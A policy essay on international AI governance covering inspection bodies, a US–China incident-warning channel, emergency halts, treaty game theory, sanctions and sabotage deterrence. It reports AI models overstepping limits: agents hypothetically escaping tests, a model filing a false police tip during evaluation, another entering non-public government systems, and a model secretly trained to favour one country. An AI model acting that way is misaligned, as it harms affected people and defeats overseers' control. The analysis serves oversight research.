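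Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in auditing AI, proposes a global body that could make binding decisions, including ordering a company to stop using a model. All companies that develop or use generative AI would pay for it, with no conditions on how it spends the money, so that no company could withdraw funding after an unwelcome decision. The body would also need its own information, so a legal right to see models and internal records matters at least as much as the funding. Making inspectors wait a year or two before taking a job with an inspected company would help too, but it would make it harder to recruit people whom every company wants to hire.

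### Concentrated power

The hardest objection to answer is that a global authority might gain control of AI and then misuse that control. An early proposal by Alexey Turchin and colleagues for a UN agency to contain AI described the agency as "functionally equivalent to a world government". Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist, argues that centralising access to frontier AI would favour both already powerful companies and malicious people willing to steal models, with illiberal effects for everyone else.

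A monopoly laboratory would be more dangerous than an inspectorate if it were corrupted or taken over. Corrupt inspectors could block a rival's project or leak secrets, but they would not own an advanced model. Whoever took over the only frontier laboratory would have AI that nobody else could match, and could use it for surveillance, cyberattacks or propaganda. People under an ordinary dictatorship can sometimes get help from abroad, but if the laboratory served every major government, there might be nobody outside who could help.

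Supporters of an international monopoly can reply that power would also be concentrated without one. In December 2026 a handful of companies, whose leaders few people had chosen, controlled the best models. An international board would at least have to answer to governments. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether competition would keep limiting each company and country, or whether one would pull so far ahead that it had a monopoly without any international safeguards.

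Several designs try to limit the authority's power or protect it from capture. Chesterman would give his agency a clear and limited mandate, centred on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on AI that people might be unable to control or contain. CIGI's plan divides the work among four bodies, so that none both makes the rules and judges who has broken them. Robert Whitfield, who has proposed a UN convention on AI, wants a parliamentary assembly to supervise the regulators. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith would put their organisation in a neutral country, which would make it harder for a great power to seize its building or pressure its staff.

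A joint laboratory would need technical safeguards too. Its members could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among five countries, so that any three could unlock them. If each country independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to misuse the model, the chance that at least three would agree would be about 0.9%. Requiring all five would reduce that to 0.001%. But if each country also had a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, requiring all five would block 41% of legitimate uses, while requiring three would block fewer than 1%.

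Dividing the key protects the stored file, but somebody has to unlock the model to train or use it. An engineer could also train it to secretly favour one country, and the other members would approve its use without knowing. Teams from rival countries could look for this by inspecting the training data, repeating parts of the training and testing the finished model, but no current test can rule it out.

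## Incident warnings and emergency response

Two governments can agree to warn each other of dangerous AI events without a treaty, an inspection body or much trust. The line they set up for these warnings, called an incident channel, needs little more than secure equipment and people on duty at both ends. It would be most useful in the first hours of an emergency, when officials abroad can see the damage but not its cause. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

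### How a warning travels

If an American company's AI agents break out of a test and start shutting down hospital computers in China, the company first has to notice and then tell the US government. Officials in Washington have to decide to warn Beijing, and somebody there has to receive the message and pass it on. Experts from both countries then have to agree on what is happening. Finally, somebody has to act. The company might cut the agents off from its servers while the hospitals block the addresses the attack comes from.

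If each of these six steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Making one step perfect would raise that only to 59%. A secure line between capitals mostly improves one step, receipt, so it can't do much by itself.

Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and AI agents take far more actions than people can review. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Both deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. California's reports also go to a state agency, which would have to pass them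 to the federal government before anyone could warn another country.

A government that knows about an accident may prefer to keep quiet. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

Even a warning sent early can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The recipient can also refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

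Joint assessment is difficult because the sender of a warning has the model's logs, the recipient has the damaged computers, and neither wants to give the other access. The last step is to act, which requires someone with both the legal power and the technical means to stop the model.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China had tried official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations. The US sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

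When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and wanted them to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. By July the two sides had not settled who would attend, and Quartz (2026) reported that China now wanted technical rather than political talks.

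On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese account mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Leaving them out was sensible because any dispute over chips could otherwise have blocked the channel.

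The two governments announced the dialogue and the channel at the end of Xi's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
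| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text kept the usual term. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general. If an American official later read "super intelligence" in its older sense, as AI far beyond human ability, the channel would cover no model that existed in 2026. The lack of a definition of an incident is a much bigger problem.

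Bessent gave the fullest account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what either side had to report, or what should happen after an alert. China's summary did not list the areas of work Bessent had described.

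Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said AI must stay under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue, and neither confirms the broader agreement on AI safety reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

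The leaders exchanged views in November, but there is no public evidence that officials held the planned session. By early December, neither government had announced an alert threshold, staff or any follow-up. They may have settled these points privately, since a channel can work without published procedures. But developers would need to know the threshold to report incidents that meet it.

The channel may also be fragile. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side concentrated on managing risk in the earlier talks, while China saw them partly as a way to stabilise relations, like past talks on climate. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. If it treated AI warnings the same way, the channel could close during a crisis, when a misunderstanding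 would be most dangerous.

### What the Cold War lines did

Commentators have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was really a pair of teleprinters. The two governments installed it in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. They chose written messages to avoid mistakes in hurried interpretation, and operators tested the line every hour.

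In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. A warning about an AI incident would serve much the same purpose by explaining an alarming event before the other side has to guess.

Each leader decided when to use the hotline. A 1971 agreement required the two countries to give immediate notice of certain events, including any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they opened nuclear risk reduction centres, where duty officers worked around the clock and exchanged notices in standard formats, for example before missile tests. Under the New START treaty alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Most were routine, but the constant traffic showed that the equipment worked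 and that someone would answer.

The centres are a better model for AI than the hotline, because most incidents will be too minor to need a president's attention. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also looks to the Cold War contacts, but argues that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. The two governments could practise with routine messages, such as advance notice of large tests of hacking agents.

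The comparison is limited because governments own their missiles and know when they have launched one, whereas an AI incident usually starts inside a company. Each side could also confirm a missile launch with its own satellites, which cannot detect an AI agent's escape from a test.

### Two tests from 2026

Most of the steps worked for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had made the discovery separately. They told the US government first, and it briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive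 American networks to move faster to newer encryption standards.

But Britain is a close ally, and no public statement showed whether Washington had also warned Beijing. American intelligence agencies have a reason to withhold such findings, because a weakness in a rival's encryption helps them spy. The US has long had an internal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days, but the rule does not require anyone to tell foreign governments. In this case, the public announcement gave the warning that might otherwise have gone through the channel.

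No system had malfunctioned, escaped or attacked anyone, so a channel limited to "incidents" might not cover a discovery that endangers computers worldwide. A better trigger would cover dangerous discoveries as well as accidents. Two companies made this discovery separately, which suggests that others could repeat it before long, so staying silent is less useful and warning others quickly is more useful.

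In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. After reviewing this and similar cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

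Even a fully staffed hotline would have had no warning to pass on during those two months. Anthropic would probably have noticed a destructive attack sooner because victims would have complained, so the delay may exaggerate how long a serious incident would stay hidden. But victims cannot always tell that an AI system caused the damage, let alone which company's system it was.

A channel should therefore also let a government ask whether an attack comes from the other side's models. Countries other than the United States and China would find this useful too. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model undergoing internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. The model belonged to a company in the United States, an Australian ally,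 so a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

Developers would probably report more minor failures if doing so carried less risk. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An equivalent for AI would collect reports of near misses before similar failures caused emergencies. It would need an exception for recklessness, or companies could use it to escape responsibility.

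### Power to stop a model

A warning is of little use if nobody can stop the system. The effect of an emergency order would depend on where the model is running.

| Target | Who could stop it | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's agents | The developer, by closing the account | Agents that other customers run |
| A model on the developer's servers | The developer, by withdrawing it | Stolen or published copies |
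| A training run | The developer or data centre operator | Models that already exist |
| A whole data centre | The operator, by cutting its connections or power | Copies elsewhere, while unrelated services stop |
| An open-weight model | Nobody worldwide, though websites could remove it | Copies that people have already downloaded |

Some governments can already force an AI service offline. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after changing its privacy measures and age checks. The order worked quickly because OpenAI controlled the servers. But it covered only people in Italy, so the model kept running for users elsewhere, and some people in Italy got around the block by making their connections appear to come from abroad.

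The European Commission's orders would likewise apply only to the EU market. American officials would probably have to rely on general emergency powers or persuade the company. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, proposed an international Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, but governments have not created it.

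An emergency order should normally require disconnecting a data centre from outside networks before cutting its power. Disconnection stops AI agents from reaching the outside world but preserves records in the chips' memory that investigators may need. A mistaken disconnection is also easier to reverse than a mistaken shutdown. To prevent abuse, the order could lapse after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. The person who issues it must be easy to reach at all hours, because an incident can begin at night or on a weekend.

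### A coordinated temporary halt

If the cause of an incident might affect several developers' models, stopping one developer is not enough. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause. The letter named no event that would trigger a pause and gave companies no way to check that their competitors had stopped.

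An emergency halt could be much shorter and begin only after a specific event. For example, either the United States or China could request a 14-day stop to frontier training and AI-led research while engineers investigated. Existing models could stay in service unless they were part of the problem. Inspectors could verify the halt fairly easily at known sites used only for training, where all the chips would be off, but less easily at sites that also served customers.

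The short duration also limits how much trust the halt requires. If China secretly kept training for all 14 days, the United States would lose two weeks of its lead. That loss might be worth accepting to prevent a serious accident, whereas losing six months could erase the lead. The country that was behind might still request halts just to slow the leader. Allowing each government one request a year would cap the total at 28 days, or about 8% of the year.

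Two weeks would be enough to fix a security flaw, change stolen passwords or retrain a monitor, but not to solve alignment. If investigators still did not understand the failure by then, governments would have to decide whether to extend the halt, and each extension would bring them closer to the lasting limits on training discussed above. The US and China announced no measure this strict in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

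### Whether warnings could do harm

Officials may fear that a warning will reveal their weaknesses to a rival. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help the rival attack the same company or copy the agent's methods. The sender can reduce this risk by describing the symptoms and the remedy but not the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they publicly moved up their own switch to newer encryption but withheld their methods and named no algorithms. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, likewise suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. If a message is too vague, however, the recipient may not know what to disconnect or may not believe the warning.

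Delay is the more serious weakness. A malicious program that doubled every hour would have eight copies after three hours and, if it found enough computers, almost 17 million after 24. A warning after three hours might stop it, but one after a day would mainly help with repairs. If ministers had to approve each message, warnings would arrive too late, so duty officers would need permission to send a first alert on their own and correct it later.

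Faster alerts mean more false alarms. Suppose officials learned of 1,000 AI incidents a year, two of which threatened the other country. If they caught 90% of the real threats and wrongly passed on 2% of the rest, they would send about 22 warnings, of which only about two would be real. That is tolerable if a duty officer responds to a warning by asking questions, but not if the warning automatically shuts down a data centre or puts armed forces on alert. The channel should therefore have at least two grades of message and require stronger evidence for the higher one.

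A government could also launch a cyberattack and then send a false warning that blames a runaway model. The recipient could ask it to prove its good faith by suspending the model and sharing enough of the logs to help stop the attack. A lying government might agree, but it would then have to give up the attack. The channel adds little to this danger, because the government could make the same excuse in public without it.

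On balance, the channel is still worth having, though these risks are a reason to design it carefully. It is cheap, and its worst likely failure is that people rely on it too much. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina recommends communication about incidents and joint or parallel exercises based on AI scenarios. In a first exercise, each government could ask a developer to report an invented accident on a Saturday night, then measure how long the warning takes to reach an engineer in the other country who could act on it.

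## Incentives to join and penalties for breaking an agreement

A government gives up almost nothing by joining a warning line, but a limit on training would require the United States and China to give up something they both want. No higher authority could make them keep their word, so such an agreement can last only if each would rather keep it than break it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is true.

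### Two powers in a race

Suppose two powers can each race to superintelligence or hold back. The table shows one power's payoff, meaning how much it values each result.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 3 |

A power that races gets 10 instead of 8 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the other also races. Each power therefore races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help, because a power that breaks it while the other keeps it still gets 10.

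Now suppose both governments conclude that racing alone is dangerous, because a developer in a hurry could lose control of its own system, and they value it at only 6. A power that expects restraint now does better by holding back, with 8 instead of 6, so joint restraint is stable. But a joint race is stable too, because 3 is still better than 0. If a power thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it should hold back when

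8p > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which means when p is above 60%. In this version of the game, verification could make all the difference. Raising each side's confidence from 50% to 70% would end the race without changing what either government wants.

Countries that fear a catastrophe can still be caught in a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which both powers race even though they expect to lose by it, because letting the rival go first would be worse still. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, but a pause could work if each side would prefer to pause as long as the other did, since they would only have to convince each other that they would do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead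 countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A government that discovers a breach also has to respond before the cheating country's lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a US–China agreement and finds that, between equally capable countries, it holds only if a country that cheated would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. Even then, both countries racing remains a possible outcome in the model. The figure's precision comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody knows the real number to within months. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement might not hold if recursive self-improvement makes a lead of two or three months decisive.

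### Why outsiders stay out

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models how many countries would join a treaty that no outside authority can enforce. The model was meant for problems such as climate change. Suppose restraint costs a country 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. If k countries restrain themselves, each of them gets 4k − 10 and every other country gets 4k.

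| Countries that restrain themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| All 10 | 30 | No outsiders |

The treaty is stable with three members. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing alone, so they would stop too, and the country that left would fall from 2 points to 0. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it would drop from 12 points to 6. In a world of ten countries, this treaty produces 90 points in total, compared with 300 under full cooperation.

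The stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 10 ÷ 4, which gives 3. If restraint costs a country 149 and gives every country 1, a treaty among 150 countries can be stable, but each of them gains only 1. Barrett concludes that voluntary treaties attract nearly everyone only when there is little to gain from them. Members can't solve this by threatening to abandon the treaty whenever a country stays out, because carrying out the threat would hurt them too.

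Some of these assumptions fit AI well. If restraint prevents a loss of control, outsiders benefit as much as members do. But an outsider that kept developing AI could gain a military advantage, which makes staying out more attractive than in the model. Barrett also assumes that members always comply, to show that free riding would remain a problem even then, but for a compute cap, cheating is a separate problem.

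The assumption that all countries are alike fits AI worst. Kenya or Portugal would give up very little by holding back, because neither has a frontier developer, while the United States and China would give up a great deal. Some countries' restraint also adds more safety than others'. If nine countries hold back but the one with the most capable models does not, the danger may hardly fall. These differences make cooperation easier in one way. The three members in Barrett's example stay in the treaty because it would collapse if any of them left, and an AI treaty would probably collapse without either the United States or China. Barrett finds that two countries in this kind of dilemma can always sustain cooperation, though three may be too many.

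Later work has also weakened the consensus that coalitions will be small. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) noted that this consensus rested on particular formulas. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that membership can be large, and can grow, if members cooperate only partially. For AI, that would favour starting with a loose cap. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) showed that more governments sign when they want to tie their successors' hands, especially where politics is unstable and polarised, as it is in the United States. But this effect is strongest when countries do limited harm to one another, and the worry with superintelligence is that the harm would not be limited.

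### Chips, models and markets

In Barrett's example, a country gives up 6 points by joining. A members-only benefit of more than 6 points, or a penalty of more than 6 points on non-members, would lead every country to join.

AI chips are the obvious benefit to reserve for members. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could jointly sell the best ones only to countries that accept the agreement, and deliver them only to monitored sites. Because countries need a continuing supply, the sellers could punish a breach by stopping deliveries. But a buyer that expects a cut-off will build its own industry, as China is doing with Huawei's chips, and the threat would weaken each year.

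Export controls, too, give a rival a reason to hold back only if doing so would get the controls lifted. Since 2022 the United States has mostly used them to keep China behind, without offering to lift them in return for limits on AI training. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, he asked for a quarter of the revenue. Offering the chips in return for inspections would have tested whether China would accept such a trade.

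Access to advanced models is a cheaper reward, and the developer can withdraw it at once. It is also easier to abuse, because a customer can use the model's answers to train a model of its own. A government that joined for the access could leave a year later and keep much of the benefit.

Countries with large markets, above all the United States, China and the EU, could restrict trade with countries outside the agreement. They could refuse only AI products from countries that fail certification, or also put tariffs on other goods, such as steel or cars. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with bringing countries into the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. AI is a harder case because the two countries that matter most also have the largest economies, and either could manage without many foreign customers or retaliate against them. World Trade Organization rules generally require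 members to treat one another's goods equally, with an exception for essential security interests. If governments used that exception to justify tariffs on steel, others would do the same for ordinary protectionism.

### Sharing the gains

A country that fears being left behind may race even if it does not want to win. Benefit sharing addresses this fear. Suppose that in the first game, the winner of a one-sided race had to hand over 4 of its 10 points. Racing alone would then be worth 6, and holding back while the other side raced would be worth 4. Holding back would be better whatever the other side did. It would earn 8 points instead of 6 if the other side held back, and 4 instead of 3 if the other side raced. Benefit sharing removes the joint race as a stable outcome with less sacrifice than any other tool in this section.

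However, a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could also refuse to pay. A government would hold back while the other raced only if it were more than 75% sure of receiving its 4 points, because racing would give it 3. A government that secretly planned to keep everything would still value winning at 10 points.

Payments in advance are more believable than promises. The United States could, for example, place shares in its AI companies with a trustee in a neutral country, and China could do the same. That would give each country a financial interest in the other's success, but it would not reduce the fear of military domination. Exchanging copies of their best models would reduce that fear, but it would also double the number of places from which a thief could steal them.

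Sharing with countries that have no frontier developers is more a matter of fairness and costs less. At the 2023 price, giving 50 countries 1,000 H100 chips each would cost $1.5 billion. But 1,000 of these chips can reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so the gift would create 50 new sites able to break the agreement. The donors could instead offer computing time in a monitored data centre. Recipients may reasonably value this less, since the donors could cut off access in a dispute.

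### Financial sanctions

The United States can do more damage with financial sanctions than anyone else, because most international banks need access to dollars. The EU has some of the same power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats severe economic sanctions as the baseline for enforcing an AI agreement and acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for anything else.

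How severe they must be depends on the chance of detection. In the first game, breaking the agreement gains a power 2 points (10 instead of 8). If q is the chance that others detect the breach and impose the penalty, they deter it only if

penalty > 2 ÷ q

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 4, and with a 10% chance it has to exceed 20, which is more than everything the cheat could win. Better verification is therefore usually an easier way to deter cheating than harsher punishment.

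Sanctions are also slow. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but the war in Ukraine continued. A sanctioned economy can hold out for years, while 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. No group of countries could impose sanctions on this scale on the United States. Imposing them on China, whose reserves exceed $3 trillion and whose factories supply much of the world, would also do great harm to the countries imposing them.

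This raises Barrett's problem with threats again. Punishing a breach would also hurt the members who imposed the punishment, so they would be tempted to negotiate instead. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That seems likely for the leaders who signed but less likely for their successors. A treaty could reduce the temptation by making sanctions start automatically unless members voted to stop them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed any one of several governments to bring back UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

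### Threats to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a penalty that works faster in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. They argue that no great power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, and that each would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a version of this may arise by default, and that the threat alone might deter countries from provocative projects.

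The United States and China could both carry out such attacks, and Russia probably could too. Such attacks are therefore the only tool in this section that works against the United States as well as China, and they don't require a treaty.

The deterrent effect of sabotage depends on whether an attack would stop a project or only delay it. In the first game, a 25% chance of losing everything would reduce the value of racing alone from 10 to 7.5, which is less than the 8 from joint restraint. If sabotage only delayed the racer by a few months and reduced the 10 to 9, racing alone would still be worth more than joint restraint. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, argues that delay is more likely. Developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have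 reached. In war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has taken part in, the two sides often sabotaged each other and both kept going.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by losing it to an attack. A government that already expects to be attacked or overtaken has little to lose by carrying on. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to justify attacks, since the United States and China are only months apart in AI development.

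Attackers would also have to know when to strike. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments can't observe a rival's progress as reliably as the plan requires. Abecassis considers the plan circular, because governments would threaten to attack in order to win inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Events since then support the concern. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, with people still supervising, and a foreign government could not have identified a day when automation began.

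Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics blame their proposal for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They argue that states will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better for them to discuss in advance what would provoke it. A vague threshold can still deter, as when American generals hint at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which leaves time to act. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on defences, which would reveal its intentions.

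Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that states would be tempted to attack rival AI projects with or without a doctrine of deterrence. Their reply is weaker on what happens as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI systems repaired security flaws faster than spies could find new ones, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a project. A false report about one data centre could then start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but weak security would also leave the models open to criminals and to theft by the rival. Deterrence will get harder still as training methods improve, because dangerous work will eventually fit in buildings too small and numerous to find.

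Abecassis would move the trigger for an attack to something that can be counted, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. If an agreement also required countries to declare those sites, the threat would have a clear purpose, and the host country would know how to avoid an attack. Without an agreement, each government would have to judge alone whether to attack, in secret and under time pressure.

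### The case for racing and the reply

Supporters of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) make four assumptions, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: developers can build it soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, national security therefore depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, holding back seems to mean letting a rival dominate. Supporters add that racing would bring cures and economic growth sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and perhaps to help with their work. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, strengthens the argument for racing because even a small lead might grow quickly.

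Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner would still face most of the dangers. Besides misaligned AI, they list misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller crises, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 22.6%, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to 18.5%. The independence assumption is questionable, as they partly concede, but their argument holds without it, because a technical solution to one danger does not prevent a frightened rival from attacking.

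Another argument against a race is that it undermines the research that is supposed to make it safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of ability. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

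The advantage of leading in AI may also be smaller than it looks. A rival that is only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model, or copy the model's abilities from its answers. An explosive acceleration in AI progress could produce a decisive lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put these arguments into a payoff table. It starts with 4 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about the prize. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing is still as good as restraint if the other side holds back (3 against 3) and better if the other side races (1 against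 0), so a cautious government would race. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the dangers further. Their conclusion therefore depends on effective cooperation being possible, which supporters of racing deny.

They leave open what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. In 2025 they thought this unrealistic, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many models had open weights. They also cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's rhetoric nor its known investments suggested that it was racing to AGI. This finding is a useful warning that announcing a race could start one. By late 2026, however, the American president was describing AI as a contest that somebody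 would win.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said that companies would need the government's help with international coordination (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

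Trump rejected the idea within a day. Speaking in Ireland, he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In terms of the first game, Trump values racing alone at 10, while Amodei and Altman fear it may be worth much less.

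By November Trump's tone was softer. Asked on television's *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that put America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) found it unclear how far this openness went. He was wrong about China, which has required companies to register public generative AI services since 2023, though those rules are mostly about content. Still, his objection suggests he might accept a limit that demonstrably binds both countries.

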